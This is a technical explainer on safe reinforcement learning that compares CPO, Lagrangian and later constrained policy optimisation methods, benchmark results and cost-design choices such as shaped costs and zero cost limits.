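d + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With the values that Achiam and colleagues used, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, this is d + 5,600ε_C. An indicator cost can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ) = 200 in any case. With a limit of 10, the bound therefore restricts the policy only if ε_C is below about 0.034. If the new policy's actions add 0.1 expected violations in just one state, the bound is already about 570.

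Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first policy is. It adds to the predicted cost a penalty for moving away from the current policy. They didn't use it because its steps might be too small. For example, if a policy is 5 units under its limit and ε_C is 0.1, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.0000008, even with no predicted change in cost. The trust region allows a KL divergence more than 10,000 times as large.

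The program can also exceed the weaker bound, because it estimates the cost and its gradient from a limited batch and solves only the approximate problem. With the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues at first estimated cost advantages without giving less weight to costs long after an action. This made the cost gradient much too large, so small corrections looked sufficient and CPO took unsafe steps. The bound also doesn't cover a round that starts so far over the limit that CPO needs a recovery step.

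### Later variants

*Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO, 2020) first takes the TRPO step for the reward alone, then moves the result to the nearest feasible point. In the example with a current cost of 25, the first step is (0.8, 0.6) and the projection turns it into (0, 0.6). The projection shortens the step, so the reward rises by only 1.8, compared with 3 for CPO. This fits the finding of Ji and colleagues that PCPO has lower costs and lower rewards than CPO.

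Other variants avoid the matrix H. Zhang, Vuong and Ross's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) introduces FOCOPS, which first solves for the best update among all policies, including those the network can't represent. The solution has a nearly explicit form, in which each action's old probability is multiplied by exp((A_R − λA_C)/μ) and the results are rescaled. Here μ controls the size of the change. FOCOPS then trains the network to match this solution as closely as possible, using only first derivatives. CUP (2022) also uses a first-order optimiser and doesn't rely on the approximate problem being convex.

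*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) changes the cost limit during training. It starts with a generous limit and alternates between two stages. The first maximises reward under the current limit, and the second minimises cost without letting the reward fall below the level just reached. The cost reached in the second stage then sets the limit when the first stage runs again.

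These two stages alone may stop at the wrong cost. The three policies in the earlier example have rewards of 800, 700 and 500 and costs of 60, 20 and 0. If the limit starts at 80, the first stage picks the 800-reward policy. The second stage can't lower that policy's cost without losing reward, so the limit settles at 60. Ma and colleagues therefore add a third stage that steers the policy towards the intended limit. They give up CPO's original aim by accepting violations during training and requiring only the final policy to be feasible.

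*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses rounds in which no nearby policy is feasible. Its method, FCPO, allows the surrogate cost to exceed the limit but subtracts σ times the excess from the objective, so every round has a solution. When a nearby policy is feasible, a large enough σ gives the same step as enforcing the constraint. In the example, at a current cost of 40, σ = 1 gives a step of about (−0.89, 0.45). The predicted cost is 31, compared with 30 for the recovery step, but the reward falls by 2.2 instead of 4.

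Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough σ, the violation never increases from round to round for any initial policy. Like CPO's stronger guarantee, the proof applies to an update that penalizes distance from the current policy. The practical algorithm replaces that penalty with a trust region to allow larger steps.

### CPO against Lagrangian methods, 2017 and 2019

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region. In their tasks, simulated robots ran in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit through most of training. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. For example, the four-legged Ant roughly met its constraint until it learned to run, at about round 350, and then its cost rose sharply before the multiplier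 could adjust. In tests with the simplest robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

In all but one of the tasks, both methods had the help of a stricter cost that also counted the predicted risk of a violation. The constraint and the reported results both used this stricter cost.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite in Safety Gym. They averaged results over 18 environments with three training runs each, and expressed them relative to PPO trained on reward alone:

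- The return is the policy's return divided by PPO's.
- The violation is the policy's excess over the limit divided by PPO's excess. It is 0 for any policy within the limit.
- The cost rate is the policy's cost rate over the whole of training divided by PPO's.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
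| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO removed only about 41% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. CPO's higher return doesn't make up for this, because Ray and colleagues rank any policy over the limit below any policy within it. With the four-legged Doggo, CPO's violation was 1.065, worse than PPO's but better than plain TRPO's 1.513. The Lagrangian methods came much closer to meeting the Doggo limits but earned almost no reward, so none of the three constrained methods solved those tasks.

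Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the stricter cost. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so inexperience with the algorithm can't explain the violations.

How the two kinds of method respond to errors probably matters too. If CPO's cost predictions are always 15 too low, it aims for 25 in every round and lands at 40. A Lagrangian method responds to the measured cost, so it eventually corrects a persistent error.

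Smaller batches may have made CPO's predictions worse in Safety Gym. Batches there contained 30 episodes for most robots, compared with about 200 for Ant running in a circle in the 2017 experiments. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the standard error of the average cost is about 9 with 30 episodes and 3.5 with 200.

### The 2023 Safety-Gymnasium results

Ji and colleagues tested more algorithms in 2023, with a limit of 25. They also divide each reward by PPO's, but they divide the cost by the limit, so 1 means exactly at the limit. On CarGoal1, where a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, the results were:

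| Algorithm | Reward relative to PPO | Cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 1.63 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The two papers' cost figures are not comparable because they use different scales. CPO's average cost here was about 41, or 1.63 times the limit, but its violation on the 2019 scale would be 0.46.

TRPO-Lagrangian is a closer match for CPO than PPO-Lagrangian is, because CPO builds on TRPO. On this task, TRPO-Lagrangian had both a higher reward and a lower cost than CPO. Comparing CPO with PPO-Lagrangian seems to show a trade of safety for reward, but those two algorithms also differ in how they improve the policy.

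Dividing by PPO's reward can also mislead. When the same robot had to run in a circle, CPO scored 1.67. Removing a constraint can't lower the best possible reward, so a score that far above 1 suggests that PPO had trained poorly.

On the speed-limit tasks, Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% while losing only 45% of the reward. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because PPO's average cost over the six tasks was about 740, and exactly meeting the limit of 25 would have cut that by 97%. By the same calculation, CPO cut the cost by 98% and lost 46% of the reward, which is practically the same result as PPO-Lagrangian's.

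During training, the costs of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both oscillated around the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian's went further above and below it. This agrees with the 2017 finding, although the two methods also differ in their underlying algorithms.

Ji and colleagues' figures also show how often each algorithm met the limit on the 20 easier navigation tasks and the six speed-limit tasks. A robot can meet a limit by hardly moving, so the middle column counts only navigation tasks where the algorithm also earned at least a tenth of PPO's reward:

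| Algorithm | Navigation: within limit (of 20) | Navigation: within limit and at least 10% of PPO's reward | Speed: within limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| CUP | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 4 | 5 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most often, but on six of those 14 tasks it earned almost no reward. By the stricter count, it ties with TRPO-Lagrangian and CUP and is only one task ahead of CPO. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, and small differences in these counts mean little because each result comes from only a few training runs. But no algorithm met both the cost limit and the reward threshold on as many as half of the navigation tasks.

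In the last column, not all the safe algorithms met the limit on the speed tasks, although Ji and colleagues state that all of them did. With the Humanoid robot, for example, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 60.

### The same algorithm in different code

Ji and colleagues also compared their own library, SafePO, with other implementations of the same algorithms. One was OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and another was a library called RL-Safety-Algorithms. The results on CarGoal1 varied considerably:

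| Code | CPO: reward, cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.78, 1.63 | 0.82, 1.09 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.94, 2.49 | 0.72, 1.04 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.46, 1.25 | 0.72, 0.91 |

CPO's cost and reward both differ by a factor of about two between implementations. For FOCOPS on CarButton1, where the robot has to press the correct button, the cost was 1.21 times the limit with SafePO and 6.02 times the limit with the original code. The implementation can also determine whether an algorithm stays within the limit. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 times the limit in SafePO but 0.77 times the limit in Safety Starter Agents.

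Despite this variation, CPO exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in the comparison in all three libraries. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO in all 12 cases. These results are better evidence for the 2019 finding than either benchmark's averages, because both methods use the same kind of trust region and the results don't depend on one team's code.

Newer claims need the same kind of check. Ma and colleagues report that their method earned more reward than common baselines under the same limit, in Safety-Gymnasium and with a walking robot. Sun and colleagues report that FCPO beat its baselines on both reward and constraint satisfaction in most tasks. Each team ran its own comparison, so the size of any advantage depends partly on how well the team implemented and tuned the older algorithms.

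## Does a yes-or-no cost tell the learner enough?

The finger's indicator cost is the same at 9.9 degrees as at rest, and the same at 20 degrees as at 11. A signal that is zero at most steps, like this one, is called *sparse*. Sparse rewards are a common obstacle in reinforcement learning, and sparse costs can cause the same problem. Its severity depends mostly on the critic, the network that predicts future cost.

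### How the critic spreads a cost over earlier steps

The critic's prediction for a state s is the expected cost now plus the discounted prediction for the next state s′:

V_C(s) = E[c + γV_C(s′)]

Suppose the joint swings outwards by 2 degrees per step, γ is 0.9, and the finger costs nothing further once it has reached 12 degrees or turned back. An accurate critic then predicts:

| Angle | 4° | 6° | 8° | 10° | 12° |
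|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted cost if the policy never turns back | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Predicted cost if it turns back half the time at each step | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1 |

The critic's predicted cost rises well before the boundary, although the indicator doesn't. In the last row, swinging on from 8 degrees has an expected cost of about 0.4 and turning back has none, so the learner can tell which action is safer even though the cost at that step is 0. Beyond the boundary, a finger returning at 2 degrees per step has three violations to come at 16 degrees and one at 12, so the predicted cost also reflects severity, measured by the time needed to recover.

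An indicator is enough in principle. But the critic has to learn these numbers from recorded episodes, and the episodes must contain both outcomes. If an early policy holds the finger at 20 degrees throughout, every recorded action has the same cost, so no action looks better than another.

The opposite problem arises late in training, when the policy has improved and few rounds contain a violation to learn from. If a policy breaks the rule in one episode per thousand and the learner collects 30 episodes per round, about 97% of rounds contain no violation. The recorded costs in those rounds are all zero, but splaying the finger still earns more reward, so the policy can drift back towards the boundary.

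### When the critic predicts too little cost

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, attribute many violations during training to critics that underestimate cost. They compared the critics' predictions in CPO and PID Lagrangian with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy, and found that the predictions were consistently too low in several environments.

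Their explanation assumes a learner that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. If two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the lower prediction is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With five actions, the lowest prediction averages about 8.1. The errors average to zero for each action, but choosing the minimum favours predictions that are too low.

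This argument fits algorithms that explicitly look for the lowest-cost action. The critics in CPO and PID Lagrangian instead predict the cost of the current policy, so the measurements are more convincing than the explanation. The rarity of violations may be part of the cause, because it leaves the critic few examples from which to learn to predict them.

An error that is the same everywhere does little harm. The cost advantage of an action is c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s), so if all the critic's predictions are 5 too low and γ is 0.99, each advantage changes by only 0.05. Errors confined to dangerous states do more harm. Suppose one action leads to a state with a true future cost of 20 and another to a state with a cost of 2. If the critic predicts 8 for the first and 2 for the second, the difference shrinks from 18 to 6, which a modest reward can outweigh.

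Gao and colleagues therefore raise the cost only near known danger. Their method, MICE, stores the states in which the previous round's policy incurred a cost. It then compares each new state with the ten most similar stored states and computes an extra cost:

c_I = √(K₁ + K₂ + … + K₁₀), where K_i = 0.001 / (ℓ_i² + 0.001)

Here ℓ_i is the distance to the i-th stored state, measured after the program compresses the states to fewer numbers. If all ten distances are 0, the extra cost is about 3.2 before rescaling. It falls to 0.95 if they are 0.1, and to 0.1 if they are 1. The critic learns from c + βc_I. The program raises the weight β when predictions are too low and lowers it when they are too high. Another factor makes β shrink over training, so the critic can converge to the true cost.

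The tests used a limit of 25, 10 million training steps and six runs per method. MICE had fewer violations than its baselines on the navigation tasks, at similar or better reward, and kept to the limit throughout training on four speed-limit tasks. The results are published as curves, without a table. When a constant of 3, 5 or 15 replaced the extra cost, the reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. This fits the calculation above, because a constant hardly changes which action looks more dangerous.

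A simpler remedy is to train two cost critics and use the higher prediction. In tests, this reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. MICE's memory keeps only states from the previous round, so it seems unlikely to help with a danger the policy last encountered fifty rounds ago.

### Negative limits and hand-made costs

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) looked for the fault in the cost function itself. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. With a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to 0.5, but with a limit of zero, neither algorithm reached zero violations, even after training converged.

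The first approach was to set a negative cost limit. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1.0, but lost much of its reward. No policy can have a negative number of violations, so every policy is over the limit and CPO ends up optimizing only the cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero. Its multiplier grows in proportion to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, so with an average cost of 2, changing the limit from 0 to −0.1 makes the multiplier grow only 5% faster.

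Next they replaced the cost with one based on the distance d_t to the nearest obstacle at step t:

c_t = max(d_{t−1} − d_t, 0)

This cost function penalizes the robot for every step that takes it closer to an obstacle, even when the obstacle is far away. CPO soon reached zero violations, but its reward was poor. PPO-Lagrangian ended close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward. He et al. conclude that a cost function can suit one algorithm and harm another. The difference may arise because CPO ignores the reward when it can't meet its cost limit, whereas PPO-Lagrangian always gives the reward some weight.

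Two variants did worse. The first removed the maximum, so that moving away from an obstacle earned a negative cost:

c_t = d_{t−1} − d_t

Neither algorithm reached zero violations with it. He and colleagues explain that negative costs make a limit of zero meaningless. The undiscounted sum shows how badly this goes wrong, because all the intermediate distances cancel:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

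If the cost at each step is the decrease in a robot's distance from an obstacle, a robot that finishes as far from the obstacle as it started has a total cost of zero, even if it drove through three hazards on the way. Adding this decrease to an indicator cost might still be useful, since it would inform the learner at every step and change the total only by d₀ − d_T, the starting distance minus the final distance.

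The second variant set the cost to 1 whenever d_{t−1} − d_t ≥ 0 and to 0 otherwise. CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but both lost most of their reward. The "or equal" in the formula probably worsened this loss, because a robot that stands still keeps the same distance and so incurs a cost of 1 at every step.

These experiments are weaker evidence against indicator costs than He and colleagues suggest, because only the pillar cost is a true indicator. Their appendix defines the hazard cost as max(0, R − d), where R is the hazard's radius and d is the distance to its centre, so this cost already increases with the depth of the intrusion. The hazard experiments therefore test the effect of having no cost before the agent reaches the boundary.

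### An evolutionary search for a better cost

None of the hand-made costs gave both zero violations and a good reward, so He and colleagues automated the search. AutoCost keeps the original cost, which they call *extrinsic*, and adds an *intrinsic* cost computed by a small neural network. The network takes eight distance-sensor readings and has one hidden layer of four units, for a total of 41 adjustable parameters.

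The search ran on a single task, in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazards:

1. Generate 50 intrinsic cost functions at random.
2. For each one, train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on the sum of the two costs, with a limit of zero.
3. Rank the cost functions by the average extrinsic cost of their two trained agents, and keep the best five. If more than five led to zero violations, keep those with the highest reward.
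4. Create the next generation by adding random noise to the survivors' parameters or multiplying them by random factors, and return to step 2.

No cost function in the first generation led to zero violations, but a growing number did in later generations. The search took 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training run.

He and colleagues then tested the winning added cost over five runs per task, with its parameters fixed. With it, both algorithms reached zero violations on the original task, on a variant with pillars, and on two tasks in which the robot pushes a box. It also worked for a wheeled car. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, while CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the added cost. The abstract's claim of zero violations "in all environments" is therefore too strong. The added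 cost also lowered the reward of both algorithms on the simple robot's tasks.

A map of the winning function shows that it adds cost in a ring around each hazard. A designer could draw such a ring by hand, and the widest margin discussed, labelled "3x", also led to zero violations. Agents trained with the evolved function earned much more reward, perhaps because the search selected for reward among the safe candidates. The evolved function could not replace the original cost, because agents trained on the evolved cost alone still had some violations, though far fewer than agents trained on the original cost alone.

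The ring may be only part of the explanation. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which is always greater than 0, so the combined cost can never meet a limit of zero. He and colleagues report that neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to the limit, even as the extrinsic cost fell to zero. The intrinsic cost therefore makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, as the negative limit does, but it concentrates the pressure near hazards, which would explain why it reduces reward less.

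### Adding the predicted risk

The stricter cost in the 2017 CPO experiments is an earlier example of this kind of addition, which researchers call *cost shaping*. Achiam and colleagues proposed it to compensate for errors in CPO's approximations. The algorithm constrains an upper bound on the cost instead of the cost itself:

c⁺ = c + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0

In their tests, Δ was the predicted risk of a violation. If a finger at 9 degrees has a 30% chance of soon passing 10, the step costs 0.3 instead of 0. The sum also keeps a useful guarantee. Since c⁺ is never smaller than c,

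J_C(π) ≤ J_C⁺(π) ≤ d

and any policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost also meets it on the indicator. The converse is false, so shaping can rule out policies that the original rule allows. The guarantee holds even if the risk predictions are poor, as long as they aren't negative, but poor predictions waste more of the allowance.

### Penalties that begin below the limit

Two recent methods are also meant to act before a violation. Both respond when the policy's expected total cost nears its limit, not when a state nears the safety boundary. If the limit is 25, they treat an average total cost of 24 differently from one of 10, but a state just inside the safety boundary, such as a finger at 9.9 degrees, still has a cost of zero.

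The first is Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization. It shares the abbreviation PCPO with the projection-based algorithm, to which it is unrelated. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract a barrier term from the reward objective. If g is the predicted cost minus the limit, the barrier is

φ(g) = −(1/τ) log(−g) for g ≤ −1/τ², and τg − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise

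where τ is a positive constant. The slope of φ acts as the penalty weight. With τ = 2, the weight is 0.05 when the policy is 10 units under its limit, 0.5 at 1 unit under, and 2 from a quarter of a unit under upwards. An ordinary logarithm would rise to infinity at the limit, so the second formula continues it as a straight line.

Yang and colleagues contrast this with Lagrangian methods, which they say apply no penalty when the cost is below the limit. That is true only while the multiplier is zero, and the multiplier often stays positive for some time after the cost falls below the limit.

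When the policy is near its cost limit, they also add a bonus for actions whose cost advantage is large compared with the remaining allowance. They say the bonus doesn't reward unsafe deviations, but the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises the cost earns the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

They tested the method on four speed-limit tasks, with six runs each. For comparison, IPO is an older algorithm that also uses a logarithmic barrier:

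| Robot (cost limit) | Proactive: reward, cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | IPO: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342, 239 | 1,307, 259 | 1,096, 247 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572, 313 | 2,785, 295 | 3,138, 344 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752, 449 | 3,444, 467 | 3,966, 505 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747, 432 | 3,303, 515 | 3,835, 476 |

The proactive method met every limit, and none of the six competing algorithms earned more reward while meeting the same limit. IPO exceeded three of the four limits, so an early penalty alone doesn't ensure compliance. Yang and colleagues set the limits at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, which allows violations on 25% to 47% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. Because the limits are so generous, the results provide little evidence about rare violations.

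The proactive method's average cost settled 3% to 6% below each limit. A Lagrangian method with a slightly lower limit might reach the same average cost, but it would probably be less stable. On HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval for the average cost was ±16 for the proactive method and ±294 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

The second method, IP3O, is from 2025. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a positive incentive inside the safe region that gradually turns into a penalty. The program minimises the usual reward loss plus η times the function

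CELU(x) = x for x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) for x < 0

where x is again the predicted cost minus the limit, and η and α are constants. Above the limit, the penalty weight is η. Below it, the weight is η·exp(x/α), which fades as the policy gets safer. A policy deep inside the limit therefore gains almost nothing from becoming safer still, which is meant to prevent overcautious behaviour.

With the settings in their experiments, the incentive acts over a very narrow range. With α = 0.5, the weight falls to 14% of η at 1 unit under the limit and to less than 2% at 2 units under. Unless the program rescales the costs, a limit of 25 leaves the incentive almost inactive below an average cost of 23. If one unit of cost is worth λ in reward near the limit, and η is larger than λ, the policy should settle at

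x = −α log(η/λ)

With η ten times λ, that is 1.2 units below the limit. In effect, the incentive sets a small safety margin.

Hazra and colleagues used a limit of 25 for their main comparisons and reported the results as graphs. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on the speed-limit tasks and on a third suite, Bullet Safety Gym. On the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, it had slightly more than the best competitor. They used a different α for each suite: 0.5 for speed limits, 1.0 for Bullet Safety Gym and 0.1 for navigation, where it gave much better rewards but frequent violations. In a separate test on two speed-limit tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 had the same effect, while raising it above 0.5 didn't make the policy much safer. The method replaces a self-adjusting multiplier with two constants that the designer has to choose.

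### What a dense cost gives up

A cost that starts before the boundary informs the learner at more steps, but its total no longer determines the violation rate. Suppose the finger's cost is the number of degrees beyond 8. A limit of 25 then allows either 25 steps at 9 degrees, with no violations, or five steps at 13 degrees, with five violations.

Dense costs can also penalise behaviour that nobody objects to, since a goal may lie right beside a hazard and a good catch may need the finger at 9 degrees. The distance-change cost is an extreme case. A finger that swings back and forth between 2 and 8 degrees fifty times accumulates 300 degrees of cost without ever breaking the rule, while a robot parked inside a hazard incurs no cost after it arrives, because it is no longer getting closer. With a positive cost limit, the swinging finger could be infeasible and the parked robot feasible.

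A dense cost also requires tuning that an indicator with a stated rate avoids, because the designer has to choose where the cost begins and how steeply it rises. AutoCost automates these choices, but it has to train 100 agents per generation. He and colleagues warn that its result depends on Safety Gym's features and may not suit other algorithms.

These drawbacks matter more when the designer can tolerate some violations. Lagrangian methods came close to a limit of 25 with plain indicators in the 2019 tests, and both baselines used by He and colleagues reached 0.5. The case for a denser cost is strongest when the limit is near zero, because violations then become too rare to learn from.

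### Training on one cost and testing on another

A designer doesn't have to use the same cost for training and evaluation. AutoCost trains its agents on the sum of two costs but ranks them by the original one, so a candidate can't win by making its own cost easy to satisfy. The 2017 CPO comparison instead plotted the shaped cost, so its curves overstate how often the robots broke the rule.

A policy trained with a shaped cost c⁺ may leave part of its violation allowance unused. If it meets a limit of 25 on c⁺ but has only 10 violations per episode, the designer can raise the limit on c⁺ and retrain until the violation count approaches 25. This recovers some reward but takes several training runs.

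A Lagrangian method could make the same correction during training by updating the multiplier from the measured indicator cost and using the dense cost only to judge individual actions. The multiplier would then stop rising once the violation rate met its limit, whatever the scale of the dense cost. The CPO version of MICE does something similar. It takes the current policy's cost from the original cost function and uses the extra cost only to predict the effect of changing the policy.

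A cost based on the degree of excess must still rank behaviours in roughly the same order as the indicator cost. The two can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, so if the requirement is a violation rate, training on the excess can increase the rate measured in testing.

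## What happens when the cost limit is set to zero?

The limit applies to the average number of violations per episode, so when it is positive, episodes with few violations can offset episodes with many. A limit of zero prohibits violations in every episode, because no episode can have fewer than zero to offset them. It also removes the gap between a safe policy's cost and the limit, which many of the methods described so far rely on.

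### From an average to a ban

If N is the number of violations in an episode, the chance of at least one is at most E[N]. An expected number of zero therefore means that violations have probability zero. Conversely, a policy whose violations have probability zero has an expected cost of zero. The two requirements are the same:

E[N] = 0 exactly when P(N ≥ 1) = 0

With a limit of zero, discounting doesn't change which policies are allowed, because it shrinks late violations without reducing any of them to zero. The scale of the cost doesn't matter either. An indicator cost and a cost measured in degrees beyond the range can rank two policies in opposite orders, but the same policies satisfy a limit of zero under both.

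*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Some limit the expected sum of costs, while others limit the chance of any violation or the cost at each step. If all their thresholds are zero and the cost is positive only when the rule is broken, the seven are equivalent, so the choice among them matters only for positive thresholds.

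If costs can be negative, a cost limit of zero no longer rules out all violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this deliberately. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a tolerated risk of 5%, its cost is 0.99995 at an unsafe step and −0.00005 at a safe one. The undiscounted sum over the episode is then N − 0.05, where N is the number of unsafe steps. A limit of zero on the expected sum therefore allows an average of at most 0.05 violations per episode, which keeps the chance of any violation to at most 5%.

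A ban also makes the best policy simpler. The best policy may have to randomise under a positive limit, but a ban requires the agent to know only which actions are forbidden in each state. These are the actions that could lead to a violation however the agent acts afterwards. If there are finitely many states and actions, removing the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal deterministic policy. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) present an algorithm that wraps around an ordinary learner and learns the forbidden actions separately from the rewards.

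### A multiplier that can't come down

The standard Lagrangian update adds η(J_C(π) − d) to the multiplier λ. When d = 0, this amount is never negative, so λ can never decrease.

Setting the limit to zero would be an improvement for a learner that finds the best policy at every λ. In the earlier example, action A brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action B brings neither. With a limit of zero, λ rises past 1, the agent switches permanently to B, the cost drops to exactly 0 and λ stops rising. The agent no longer switches endlessly between A and B, as it did with a limit of 0.3.

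A neural network, however, usually keeps some small probability of choosing A. If that probability never falls below 1%, λ grows by at least 0.01η in every round of training. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong argue that results then depend heavily on the starting value of λ. A low value permits unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

In the tests, λ started at 0.001 and was updated by Adam, an optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.035. Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, so λ could reach about 35 over 1,000 rounds. The usual division by 1 + λ would then leave the reward with less than 3% of the weight. PID control is a partial exception because its proportional and derivative terms shrink when the cost falls, but its integral term also can only grow.

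Setting the limit to zero also removes the theoretical bound on λ. Suppose some policy stays φ below the limit. At the best multiplier λ*, that policy's Lagrangian is its return plus λ*φ, which can't exceed the best feasible return. So λ* is at most the difference between the two returns divided by φ. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states the bound as 1/φ, which corresponds to returns that differ by at most 1. In the example with three policies and a limit of 25, the 700-reward policy is 5 units under the limit and earns 12.5 less than the best mixture, so λ* is at most 2.5. With a limit of zero, φ is zero and the formula gives no bound. Any weight above 10 still makes the violation-free policy the best in that example, but a designer couldn't have worked out that threshold from the limit.

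Some papers use "zero constraint violation" for something other than a cost limit of zero. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), it means that the expected cost stays under a positive limit throughout training. The algorithm must be given in advance a policy whose expected cost is strictly below that limit. No such policy exists when the cost is non-negative and the limit is zero.

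### CPO in permanent recovery

With a cost limit of zero, CPO rarely finds a feasible policy inside its trust region, so most of its updates are recovery steps, which ignore the reward.

Wagner and colleagues give a small example of how this can lead to a poor policy. At the start, action a leads to a second state, and reaching that state earns a reward of 1. In the second state, a risks a violation but b does not. The best policy picks a and then b, for a return of γ at no cost.

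Suppose the initial policy mixes both actions in both states. It can reduce its expected cost by choosing action a less often in the second state or by going there less often, and a recovery step does both. No update makes the agent go to the second state more often, since that would raise the cost and use up part of the trust region with no benefit. The return therefore never exceeds γ times the initial probability of going to the second state.

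The loss is easy to calculate if the steps are very small and we leave discounting aside. Let p be the probability of going to the second state and q the probability of the risky action once there, both starting at 50%. The cost is proportional to pq, and recovery steps follow the path

p/(1 − p) = 1/(2(1 − q))

As q falls to zero, p falls to one third. The agent ends up safe but collects the reward only a third of the time, although it could do so every time at no risk.

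The example depends on the order of the old and new policies in the KL divergence, which Wagner and colleagues reverse from CPO's original. In their order, dropping an action altogether makes the divergence infinite, so q never reaches zero and CPO never leaves recovery. With the original order, an exact solver could drop the risky action once q was small, and p could then rise. The order makes little difference in practice because the usual neural network policies never give an action a probability of exactly zero.

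### A fraction of the possible reduction

Wagner and colleagues propose Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, or SB-TRPO, which has no separate recovery phase. In each round it finds the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region but requires only a fraction β of it, leaving the rest of the step free to raise the reward:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β(J_C(π_k) − c*) and average KL divergence ≤ δ

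Here c* is the lowest cost in the trust region. If the current cost is 40 and c* is 30, β = 0.75 requires the next policy's cost to be at most 32.5. The problem always has a solution, because the lowest-cost policy in the trust region meets this requirement. With β = 1 the method reduces to CPO with a limit of zero, except that it breaks ties during recovery in favour of reward. With β below 1 the target keeps moving down, so the method doesn't tolerate a fixed amount of harm.

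For a neural network, the program computes two steps. Δ_R is the best step for the reward alone and Δ_C is CPO's recovery step. The program then takes the mixture

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_R + μΔ_C, with μ = (bᵀΔ_R + ε)/(bᵀΔ_R − bᵀΔ_C)

where b is the cost gradient and ε the required reduction. This is the smallest μ that achieves the reduction, and μ is 0 if the reward step achieves it alone. The earlier two-parameter policy, in which splaying the finger adds 4 to the reward and 10 to the cost while gripping adds 3 to the reward, gives these steps at β = 0.75:

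| Update | Step (splay, grip) | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO recovery | (−1, 0) | −10 | −4.0 |
| SB-TRPO, exact solution | (−0.75, 0.66) | −7.5 | −1.0 |
| SB-TRPO, mixture | (−0.75, 0.08) | −7.5 | −2.75 |

The mixture keeps some of the reward that recovery loses, but much less than the exact solution does. Wagner and colleagues use it because they consider the exact calculation numerically fragile for large networks.

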